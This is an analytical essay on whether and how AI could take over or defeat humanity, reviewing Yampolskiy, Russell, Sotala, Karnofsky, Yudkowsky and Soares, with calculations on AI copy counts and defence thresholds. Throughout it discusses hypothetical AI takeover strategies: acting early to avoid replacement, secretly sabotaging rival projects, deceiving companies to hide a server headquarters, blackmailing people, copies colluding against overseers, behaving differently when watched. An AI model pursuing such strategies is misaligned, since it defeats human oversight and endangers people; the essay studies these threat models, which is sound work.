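Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof that superintelligence is unpredictable, meaning that we cannot predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

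The supposition is that somebody can consistently predict the AI's decisions, meaning all of them. If it is false, everyone fails to predict at least one decision. A person who foresaw 999 decisions out of 1,000 might still be much less intelligent than the AI, if the remaining one was a stroke of genius. Different people might also miss different decisions, in which case each decision would have been foreseen by at least one person.

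The step from predicting a decision to being able to make it is doubtful too. A patient person with a copy of Deep Blue's code could work through it with pencil and paper and eventually arrive at its next move, without understanding anything about chess strategy. One could reply that the person and the code *together* play as well as Deep Blue. That is fair, but it means that the proof covers only unaided people. The people who oversee an AI will have computers, and perhaps a copy of the AI that they can run in a sealed environment to see what it does. (A copy that realises it is being watched may behave differently, which is a good reason to distrust this method but has nothing to do with the proof.)

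The next step, inferring that someone who makes the same decisions as a smarter agent is equally smart, works at best one domain at a time. Anyone who can predict a superintelligence's every move at noughts and crosses can play the game equally well. This is consistent with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority only in virtually all domains of interest.

So the proof gives good reason to doubt that an unaided human could foresee everything a superintelligence does, though few people believed that anyway. Yampolskiy says it still allows predictions that are better than chance, and he quotes several writers who expect to make them. Bostrom thought it fairly predictable that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and he thought economics could be used to partly predict how competing agents would behave. Michael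 Nielsen, a physicist, suggested ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some physical processes are predictable on a larger scale even though nobody can predict their details without simulating them in full.

Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability will always make a completely safe AI impossible. An essay by the philosophers Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum helps to show why. They argue that safety research is about whether an AI's actions lead to outcomes in some target set, such as all outcomes in which humanity survives. That doesn't require anyone to predict each output, and an AI whose every output people could predict would be rather pointless. But they insist that someone has to predict whether the outcomes fall in the set, and that being told the AI has good goals is not enough, because finding out a trained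 system's goals largely means predicting what it will do.

People may also be able to check a plan that they could never have found. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but confirming that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes only a few seconds. Similarly, a simple program can verify an argument that eluded mathematicians for generations, as with the computer-checked proofs that AI produced in 2026. This works because mathematicians have agreed exactly what counts as a valid step. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless plan in biology or politics, and a strongly uncontainable AI could propose a plan that looks useful but is designed to do harm, like an air conditioner built to poison the house.

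### Limits in principle

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss another impossibility result, by Alfonseca and colleagues, which applies to weak programs as well as clever ones. It rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. An AI could run any such program and start hurting people if that program stops. A test that could decide whether each possible AI is safe would also have to decide whether each of these programs stops, so no such test can exist.

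As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the same reasoning shows that no general test can tell whether a program behaves like a calculator. People still build reliable calculators by writing programs whose behaviour they can check, so they don't need a method that works on every possible program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this will be harder with AI, because a highly intelligent system can presumably run any program. They put the burden on engineers to show that a particular AI's harmful behaviour doesn't depend on its doing so.

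They also offer their own argument, which they admit is less rigorous. They say no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. But if people had a fairly simple method for predicting whether an AI's deliberations would lead it to do harm, a sufficiently intelligent AI could apply the method to itself and learn the result in advance, so they conclude that no such method can exist.

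Even if both premises are true, the conclusion rules out only simple methods that give certainty. It doesn't rule out a method that is right 99.9% of the time, and it may not rule out one that takes much more computing power than the AI itself. The two philosophers accept that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain might predict whether that person will have pasta or ratatouille for dinner. Their premise about deliberation also seems less plausible for broad outcomes than for details. Parents planning a holiday don't know where they will go, but they know they won't steal to pay for it.

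A different question is whether some things lie permanently beyond human understanding. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. A rat's mind, for example, is presumably closed to electrons. People in the eleventh century weren't cognitively closed to air conditioning, because a good teacher could have explained it to them. The comparison between centuries is therefore evidence that a superintelligence would know facts we don't, but not that we would be unable to follow an explanation. Other AI systems, if honest, could help humans understand a strange plan if humans lacked only facts, but not if humans were unable to form the concepts involved.

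### Russell's chimpanzees

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares us to chimpanzees. He told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that chimpanzees, if asked how humans could wipe them out, "probably wouldn't be able to give you all the right answers". They may well lack the concepts they would need. In the article, carried by Gulf News, he says that a future AI could take lethal action beyond our understanding, for example by removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. He stresses that current systems are not a threat of this kind and thinks that human misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two.

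Russell's point is about which options the weaker side can think of, so it differs from the argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. If a much smarter opponent has options that people can't think of, people's failure to think of a workable way to kill everyone is not strong evidence that there isn't one.

The better people are at searching for a method, the more strongly a failed search suggests that none exists. Suppose somebody thinks there is an even chance that a workable method exists, and experts then look for one and find nothing. Let *q* be the probability that they would miss an existing method. The probability that a method exists then falls from 50% to *q*/(1 + *q*). If the experts know little about the domain and *q* is 0.9, it falls only to 47%. If they know the domain well and *q* is 0.1, it falls to 9%. In noughts and crosses, *q* is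 practically zero, so a failed search means that there is almost certainly no method.

This calculation supports Russell's argument but also shows its limit. Since *q* can't be more than one, a failed search can never raise the probability above the initial 50%. Not knowing the means can keep people from dismissing a danger, but they need a separate reason to fear it.

A critic might add that, by this standard, people in 1942 should have feared that an atomic bomb would end the world in a way no physicist could imagine. But a bomb could have done so only by accident, while an AI that was trying to get rid of people would be looking for such a way. This is a reason to take unknown means more seriously with AI than with other technologies, though only if one already thinks the AI would be trying and would be good at it.

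The psychologist Steven Pinker has a reply that bears on how large *q* is. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Pinker's view that any intelligence is good at some problems and not others, and is limited by its knowledge of the world, which only observation and experiment can provide. Alexander answers that each generation of GPT models has plainly been more intelligent than the last, that this trend will at some point take them past humans, and that his argument requires nothing more. That is a good answer to anybody who doubts that AI will overtake us, but it doesn't address Pinker's point about knowledge. An AI can't use a fact about the world until it has learned or inferred it. If a strategy depends on unknown biology, somebody probably has to do experiments, which take time and which other people may notice. However, an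 AI can infer a good deal from data that humans have already collected but failed to understand.

### Can anyone test the claim?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects to estimates such as Hubinger's. She told the Guardian in September 2026 that claims about human extinction are inherently unscientific because they can be neither refuted nor confirmed. According to MK's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), she also says that people who can't provide evidence for a scenario have no scientific basis for the number they attach to it. The lack of concrete examples of what a superintelligent AI would do makes the claims even vaguer. Some of those who give the warnings admit that examples are hard to provide, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its conduct. He wrote that it is "very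 difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

The complaint that these probabilities are poorly founded is largely right. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of disaster at 10% to 20% but says that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the forecasts vary widely "because we are clueless", and The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives her examples. Nine forecasters put the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a study involving 89 people with good forecasting records put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. Some of the gap arises because the forecasts cover different events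 and dates. But cluelessness is as much a reason to doubt the low figure as the high one, and the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't make disaster any less likely.

Russell does suggest some mechanisms, such as an AI using robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hacking early-warning systems to convince people to start a nuclear war. People can examine even his example of an action beyond our understanding, which is removing oxygen from the atmosphere. The atmosphere holds about a million billion tonnes of oxygen, so one can ask what it would take to remove it and how long people would have to react.

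A claim that an AI could threaten the world is easier to evaluate when it specifies a mechanism. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. MK reports several replies. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus cited a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could break into only small, weakly defended systems by itself. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, said that the internet is too varied for a single botnet to persist everywhere and that traffic tends to route around damage. These replies could turn out to be wrong, particularly because they concern a model that Anthropic has since improved on, but they show that Amodei's claim can be tested against evidence, unlike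 the claim that a smarter AI "would think of something".

Amodei's claim is hard to refute because he said only that a swarm *could* do this. If September 2027 passes without incident, he can say that the ability existed and nobody used it. Testing the claim would require measuring the ability directly, for example by letting agents attack a realistic copy of well-defended systems.

In 1942, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction that consumed the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others asked whether the reaction could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and found that it could not. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts this work and argues that AI needs the same discipline. That seems right for claims that state a mechanism. But the physicists'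 claim was better suited to calculation, because they had to rule out only one reaction, while anyone arguing that AI is safe because it lacks the means to do harm has to rule out every possible means.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks that waiting for proof would be a mistake. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he says he isn't claiming precision, and he expects the main disagreements to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He may be right, since a claim can be true even if the only decisive test would kill the people running it. But his argument is about how to act under uncertainty, and is not evidence for the 50% estimate.

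### What would count as evidence

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay from the company Mechanize, makes a more demanding version of the complaint, but one that could be answered. It says that it would be unreasonable to ask for direct evidence from a hostile superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. It asks instead that a theory about future AI make predictions about earlier systems, and calls a theory without any such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". The essay applies this standard to a theory about AI's motives, but the standard also suits a theory about AI's abilities. A commenter on the essay replies that logical arguments are evidence too, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Logic can show that such behaviour is possible, but estimating how likely it is requires knowing something about how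 systems change as they improve.

Some parts of the wider argument have already been tested against data. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) looks for signs of an intelligence explosion, in which AI redesigns itself at an accelerating pace, and finds only smooth relationships between computing power, data and performance. By October 2026, however, METR thought that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was the main reason, so the evidence on this point now gives more support to the worry than it did. Even smooth progress is less reassuring than it sounds, because a chess program that improves by the same small amount each month will still go from usually losing to a particular opponent to usually winning within a few months.

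If the danger comes from strategies that people can't anticipate, then weaker systems should already be surprising experts in rich domains, and should surprise them more as they improve. To test this, specialists could list every route they think might work before an AI attempts some task, such as breaking into a simulated company. The share of successful routes missing from their list would be a rough estimate of *q* for that kind of task. If that share rose from one model to the next, even though the specialists had learned from the previous round, that would be evidence for Russell's view, while a fall towards zero would be evidence against it. The test counts only successful routes because a clumsy or random agent would also do many things the specialists didn't expect.

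The same experiment could test for strong uncontainability. The specialists would see the AI's plan before the AI carried it out and say whether they expected it to work. If they kept rejecting plans that then succeeded, they would be like people in the eleventh century looking at the air conditioner. The Hugging Face attack doesn't seem to have been such a case. MK reports that Niels Rogge, an engineer at the company, attributes it to poor human oversight and an enormous amount of computing power, neither of which is hard to understand. The attack is better evidence that an AI can act outside the domain its developers had in mind than that it can use means beyond human understanding.

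Results from simulated companies may not carry over to the whole world, which is much richer, but they would still help people say what they expect and why. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, thinks that forecasters with no past cases to count can still study mechanisms and test components, as long as they state their assumptions and say which observations would change their minds. For example, a worried person could name the share of unlisted routes that would reassure them, and a sceptic could name the share that would alarm them.

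Evidence of safety could also come from limits that apply to every plan of a certain type. A chess spectator who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still be certain that it won't checkmate a lone king with only a king and one bishop, because no such position exists. In the real world such limits would have to come from physics, or from things that a whole class of plans requires, such as time, energy, materials or human help. If every plan of some type needed a laboratory, people could guard against all of them by controlling laboratories, without anticipating any particular plan. But it is hard to show that the requirement has no exceptions, since an AI looking for one might find one that people had missed.

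## Dangerous AI short of superintelligence

An AI could do worldwide harm with strategies people already know, if it were good enough at them. Sotala and Karnofsky both put the threshold below superintelligence. Sotala argues that a few particular skills would be enough, and Karnofsky argues that large numbers of AIs would be.

### Crucial capabilities

An AI might be as dangerous as a superintelligence even if it were bad at poetry and tax law, as long as it had the skills that would let it take over, which Sotala calls *crucial capabilities*. His examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he expects there are others, including some that nobody knows about yet. In the published chapter, he says such capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, and full superintelligence.

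An overall score can therefore be a poor guide to danger. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, combines many benchmarks into one index. In September 2026, according to its *Data Insights* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that index and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. To somebody worried about hacking, the software result would matter much more than the mathematics record.

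A single skill may not be enough, however. An attack on computers worldwide would also take planning, money and concealment, and hardly any human is outstanding at all of these. People mostly improve in one field at a time, but a new general-purpose model is usually better than its predecessor at most things. This weakens the sceptical argument that AIs will be too specialised for any single one to be good enough at everything a takeover involves. Companies also want AI that can plan years ahead, persuade customers, manage staff and protect computers, because running a large business involves all of that. An AI could therefore pick up most of the skills for a takeover without anybody training it for one.

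### How defences move the threshold

How skilled an AI must be to be dangerous depends on the world's defences, so better defences can raise that threshold a great deal. If an attack has to get past four independent barriers, each of which stops half of the attempts that reach it, about 6% of attempts succeed. If defenders improve each barrier to stop 80%, an equally skilled attacker succeeds in only 0.16% of attempts, roughly 40 times fewer.

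A person who commands a nuclear arsenal needs no unusual intelligence to use it, because physicists and engineers have already built the weapons, soldiers stand ready to carry out the order, and no country has a reliable defence against a large attack. An AI with the same authority would need hardly any skill, though one without it would have to be capable of obtaining it or deceiving somebody who has it. Turchin and Denkenberger point out in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that computers far too simple to count as intelligent have come close to causing a nuclear war. Computer errors were among the main causes of past near misses, and quick action by people such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, in 1983, prevented a war.

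The threshold can also fall while AI stays the same. Turchin and Denkenberger expect power generation, transport and food production, which once ran without computers, to become completely dependent on them. The same cyberattack would then do much more damage. But defenders can raise the threshold by using AI to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does. Evaluators may therefore have to repeat a test that showed a model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if the model hasn't changed.

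According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of part of his book, Bostrom asks which sets of abilities would let a "wise singleton" eventually take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton has no opponents or internal disagreements, and a wise one is patient and careful about existential risks. Bostrom thinks human intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas. Much of the ability an AI would need for a takeover on Earth is therefore the ability to beat whoever tries to stop it.

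### Acting early on poor odds

As Sotala argues, rivals can make it reasonable for an AI to act early, even if its chance of success is low. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts today, and would have a 60% chance in a year if nobody interfered. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will act first or that its developers will replace it, waiting gives it only a 6% chance of success, so acting today is better. Waiting would be better only if the AI had more than a one in six chance of getting through the year undisturbed.

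Sotala also suggests that an AI might turn on its developers for a goal short of world domination, such as more freedom to act by itself or a position from which it could resist a stronger AI later. The level of ability at which an AI first does this could therefore be very low.

Desperate attempts would mostly fail, but there could be many of them. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. Failures would also lead to precautions. If the precautions after each failure halved the next AI's chances, the probability of at least one success would be only about 19%. Small failures could therefore serve as warnings that make the world safer, but Sotala thinks that a failed attempt could kill hundreds of millions of people.

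### Risks at each level of AI

Turchin and Denkenberger classify risks by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the harm. They use "global catastrophe" only for human extinction or the end of civilisation, a much higher threshold than ten million deaths. Even so, they find possible catastrophes at every level of AI power and conclude that no single safety method would prevent them all.

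The lowest level is *narrow AI*, which may be superhuman in one area but can't improve itself. They discuss computer viruses that use some AI to adapt to many kinds of machine and to trick people into installing them. They don't think such a virus would cause extinction if it affected only one kind of system, but it might if it could affect nearly all computers, or if many viruses struck at once. Narrow AI could also give its owners a decisive advantage, for example by helping the secret service of a nuclear superpower make better use of the weapons, information and money it already has. In most of these cases a human makes the mistake or chooses to attack, so methods for controlling a superintelligence would be of little use, and monitoring the people involved might help more.

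*Young AI* is somewhat more capable than most humans and has begun to improve itself, but is not yet superintelligent. Its owners might turn it off and other AIs might overtake it, so Turchin and Denkenberger think that almost any young AI would begin by securing its survival and gathering resources. A benevolent one would behave much like a hostile one at this stage, although it might choose a less harmful route if that didn't endanger its success. The last level is *mature AI*, which has already taken over the world. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger to peak earlier, after the first AI begins improving itself and before one or more AIs hold global power.

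A young AI would have to hurry more if its rivals were close behind. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about a hundred teams were working towards general AI and would succeed at evenly spaced times over two years. The teams would then finish about seven days apart, which might not give the first AI enough time to gain a decisive lead. The guess of a hundred looks too high if only the leading developers count. Five companies spread evenly over two years would finish nearly five months apart, which would give the first AI more time to prepare and people more time to notice it.

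### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes a different threshold and recommends watching for *strategically superhuman agents*, which are AI agents better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The skills involved are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen, such as predicting what people will do, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over several years while adjusting to events. An agent with these skills could have large gaps elsewhere, because it could pay people to do things it couldn't, such as solve a Rubik's Cube.

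Sotala describes a scenario in which an AI is dangerous without needing any skill at making weapons. Google starts following the AI's strategic advice and becomes more powerful as a result. The AI nudges the company into increasingly questionable actions and writes code, too complicated for people to understand, that secretly sabotages other AI projects. By the time society objects, Google is too powerful to stop.

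The essay also claims that AI agents will not pose existential risks until they reach the human level in strategy. This is compatible with Sotala's warning about a less capable AI that kills ten million people. If the claim is extended to AI used as a tool, it conflicts with some of Turchin and Denkenberger's cases, because a human can supply the strategy and the AI only the missing skill.

One commenter objects that the threshold could rise as people use AI to improve their own planning, so agents might never overtake the best human groups. The essay's author accepts this in principle but doubts it will happen, because an AI could use most of the same aids, except for brain implants. Another commenter doubts that humanity would have lost if a well-designed strategist were running on a laptop with no money. The author replies that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman, because the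 definition includes the resources it can actually use.

That reply saves the definition but makes it less useful as a test. Before release, a developer can measure a model's skill at planning but not the money, contacts and authority that customers will later give it. The same model could fall below the threshold on the laptop and above it when put in charge of a large company.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

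In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks what would happen if AIs with human-like skills in research and planning cooperated to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside why they might do so. He defines "defeat" as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody.

He assumes an AI that can do anything a human could do working remotely from a computer. Such a system costs far more to train than to run, just as Microsoft spent far more developing Windows than anyone spends running it. After training, the developer can use the same computers to run copies of the AI.

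Suppose that training an AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> elementary calculations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> per second. The same amount of computing used for training could run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with a working-age world population of about five billion. The copies would equal around 6% of that population and would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. They could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on each one, and their number might rise into the billions.

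Karnofsky made these assumptions in 2022 about an AI that might arrive around 2036. He took them from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain, but he adjusted her figures. He assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the computing in her central estimate, and that training it takes ten times what she expected developers to be able to afford by 2036. Without these adjustments, the AI would take 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second to run and 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, which gives only about three million copies. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than his, but the AI would also take more computing to train and would probably arrive later.

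By this calculation, an AI that takes less computing to train starts with fewer copies. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If human-level AI comes from a training run of this size, the same amount of computing would run only about 160,000 copies for a year, using Karnofsky's figure for the computing each copy needs. His example has hundreds of millions of copies, some 2,000 times more.

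A commenter under *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimated the AI population differently. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and the computing power used to train a model can produce roughly as many tokens as the model was trained on. If that was 20 trillion tokens, and a person's thinking in a working day amounts to about 240,000, the model could produce about 330,000 working years of text, which is close to the estimate for Grok 4. The commenter expected the population to level off as developers ran out of training text, unless they found a way to generate useful data. He gave generated data only a 30% chance of making a big difference with language models, but thought this more likely if training moved towards practice in simulated environments.

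### How many copies could run in 2026?

BlueDot's *Counting AGIs* estimates the initial population of AGIs by dividing the computing power likely to be available by what one copy needs. A critic in the discussion under the post objects that it considers only about one training run's worth of computing, when most of the world's chips might soon be running human-level AI. That could happen if somebody stole the model, the AI escaped, or competitors built their own. A company whose AI can do any remote job could also outbid every other customer for computers. The post's defenders reply that much computing power is committed under long contracts and that governments might restrict access. These obstacles seem likely to delay the spread by months rather than prevent it, unless a government acts decisively.

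Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading companies were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that 480,000 such chips do about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day in practice. Using Karnofsky's figure for computing power per copy, the five companies could have run about 15 million copies at once, or 1.5 million if each copy needed ten times as much. OpenAI could have run about four million of the 15 million. Its computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate it could run 300 million copies by about the start of 2029. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* gives a reason to expect slower growth. The leading companies have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and eventually their growth will be limited by how fast the world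 makes chips.

Comparisons with the brain may be misleading, so Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* also counts tokens. It estimates that OpenAI's models could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day on the hardware the company had in 2025. At 240,000 tokens per person per day, that would equal about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gives about seven million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same hardware by a common estimate of the brain's computing power gives only about 100,000. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million is at the very top of the 90% range, but the range is so wide that this is little evidence for his figure.

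These "digital workers" also differ from the workers in Karnofsky's argument, who can do any remote job, because Epoch AI counts only work on tasks that AI can already do. If a plan has ten essential steps and the AI cannot do one of them, all seven million copies will be stuck at that step. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so they are less useful than the same number of people with different experience.

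People run far fewer agents than the hardware would allow. Measured by running time, agents in OpenAI's research organisation did less total work than the human staff until June (OpenAI, 2026). By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day, an average of about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of daily users across the company had more than 60 hours of agent work done in a day, which requires two or three agents running continuously. People still set the research priorities and judge the results, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*.

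Yudkowsky and Soares think the number of AI instances will matter only briefly, if at all. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. It argues that getting a computer to do something at all is the hard part, and that doing it quickly and in great volume comes soon afterwards. A new human takes decades to raise, while a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. So there would be little time between the first AI that *could* take over with a million instances and the first that has a million instances.

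The figures for 2026 mostly support this argument. Developers have the hardware to run millions of copies of today's models, and the main thing missing is the ability of each copy to do everything a skilled person can. The argument is weaker if the first human-level AI takes a lot of computing to run. One commenter on *Counting AGIs* expects that it will, because developers can make a model more capable by letting it do much more computing on each problem. They might reach human level only by using every such method at once, perhaps including millions of instances working together. All those instances would then make up a single human-level AI, and developers would need more efficient methods or more chips to run the army that Karnofsky describes.

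### Would rival AIs protect people?

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, a single AI may be unable to defeat the rest. A rogue system that hacks better than any human might face a thousand equally good systems guarding the computers it wants to enter. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many stories about AI. But he says the objection fails if the AIs have goals different from ours and are willing to work together, because the outcome then depends on the number and resources of all AIs compared with those of humans.

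A commenter on Karnofsky's essay doubts that AIs would unite, arguing that corporations want their AIs to serve them and will use other AIs to check that they do. Karnofsky replied that nobody can take such effective control for granted, and that he was asking only what AIs could do if they were aimed at defeating humanity. That is fair, but his conclusion then depends on the cooperation among AIs that the commenter doubts.

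The commenter also argued that AIs with different owners would need some way to tell whether they could trust each other, such as inspecting each other's code, and that overseers could use the same methods to inspect the AIs. If the AIs conspired by email, a human could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. Another commenter added that slave revolts have usually failed, and that it is hard to coordinate billions of participants. These points seem strongest for AIs from rival companies. Copies of a single model have less need to negotiate, since each can guess what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. If a company also uses copies of that model as overseers, the balance of power inside the company may provide little protection.

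There is also an economic argument against a revolt. While power is shared, an AI can usually get more of what it wants by trading and obeying the law than by risking a war. Suppose it can expect a share *c* of the world's resources if it cooperates, a share *w* if it attempts a takeover and succeeds, and nothing if it fails. If the probability of success is *p*, an attack is worthwhile only if *pw* exceeds *c*. An AI that could get 30% peacefully or 90% by conquest would need a better than one in three chance of success. AIs might also value laws that protect the weak, because newer models will eventually make them obsolete too.

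The same formula shows when the argument fails. An AI that expects its developers to delete it next month has almost nothing to lose. If its *c* is 1%, it should attack whenever its chance of winning is above about 1.1%. Sotala's desperate AIs are in this situation. The argument also fails if AIs as a group become much stronger than humans, because they could then share everything among themselves and leave people out. Humans could no longer offer useful work or threaten serious resistance, and would depend on laws that the AIs had other reasons to keep.

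People could lose control to AIs even if the two never came into conflict. In another of Sotala's scenarios, companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI because it works well and makes money. Eventually AIs make all the decisions, and society depends on them too much for people to take back control. Competition between companies speeds this up, so a balance of power that prevents a sudden coup could make a gradual loss of control more likely.

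### Bodies, servers and robots

Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous even if they have no bodies and run on computers that people could switch off. He asks the reader to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them. They could earn money, hire or blackmail people, and control machines from a distance, and AIs could do the same.

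He accepts that if everyone realised what the AIs were doing, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. So the AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, where they could run computers safely. Human allies might rent the property, making it look like an ordinary business, or the AIs might deceive a company into thinking its servers were doing normal work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

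Keeping the number of AIs small would help less than one might expect, because the danger also depends on how many computers could run them. Karnofsky describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman. If the world is full of computers that could run human-level AI but don't, a single escaped AI could rent some of them, earn money and multiply, with few other AIs competing for the computers.

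Karnofsky calls this sketch speculative, and it involves many steps that people might detect. He expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because in civil wars people start fighting quite suddenly when they see a chance to win together. His view is more convincing if AI already runs much of the economy when the conflict starts. If AIs mostly write software under supervision, people would be much more likely to notice them acquiring a secret headquarters.

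One commenter on his essay points out that AIs would stop running if power stations failed, so they can't get rid of humans until robots can run a basic economy. The commenter thinks this would take thousands of robots with roughly human physical abilities, and that a million would probably be enough. Another replies that AIs could run on existing chips and salvaged parts for decades before they had to make their own. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect an AI to use human infrastructure for as long as it needs to, for example by having existing robots build better robot factories.

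The need for robots is a real obstacle for an AI that wants to replace humanity and survive. It is less of an obstacle for an AI that takes over but keeps people working, and no obstacle for one that causes a catastrophe without caring whether it survives. An AI that destroyed much of civilisation and itself would kill millions of people without gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

### Sudden thresholds

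Both arguments would be easier to act on if AI approached the dangerous level slowly and visibly. In If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that smooth progress can have sudden effects, and they compare AI to nuclear fission. Adding a little uranium to a lump can raise the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to from 0.99 to 1.01, without changing the underlying physics. At 0.99, the reaction dies out, and a starting population of 100,000 neutrons falls to about four after a thousand generations. At 1.01, the same population grows about 21,000 times over the same number of generations.

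AI development might have a tipping point if AIs build better AIs, which then build better ones still. Progress would accelerate if each improvement made the next one easier by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding it, and would fade otherwise. The speedup METR found at Anthropic, which was much larger than the one OpenAI measured in its own work, suggests that this feedback is real, but doesn't establish that it is strong enough to sustain itself without more chips and researchers.

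Yudkowsky and Soares's other analogy is with chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the moon. Our ancestors' brains grew by small steps, so some of those steps must have had large effects. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows which ability made the difference. It may have been language, for instance. AI has had some command of language from the start, so it may not have the same threshold to cross.

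Size alone is a poor guide to where a threshold might be. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion adjustable parameters to GPT-4 with an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion. That equals five or six successive increases, each as large as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to ours. The models improved enormously, but none of those increases gave them control of anything. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that something else is missing, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and that AI may leap ahead once developers supply it. This is possible but hard to test until somebody specifies the missing ability.

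The main conclusion requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, not that they improve in a sudden jump. Speed still matters because it determines how much warning there would be. Even steady progress could bring a fairly abrupt change when attackers overtake defenders. If a government waits for an AI that is slightly better than humans at everything, a less general system may already have become dangerous through one crucial capability.

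## How far greater intelligence makes up for fewer resources

Many arguments about AI takeover assume that a sufficiently intelligent side will beat a less intelligent one that has more money, weapons and people. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. He thinks it is pointless to discuss the details of such a fight, because the amateur can't expect to win. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal replies that the amateur can win if the grandmaster starts without a queen.

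In a chess game played at *material odds*, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. This handicap tests how far skill can make up for missing resources. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that a single family of chess programs had played a million handicap games on the website Lichess by December 2025.

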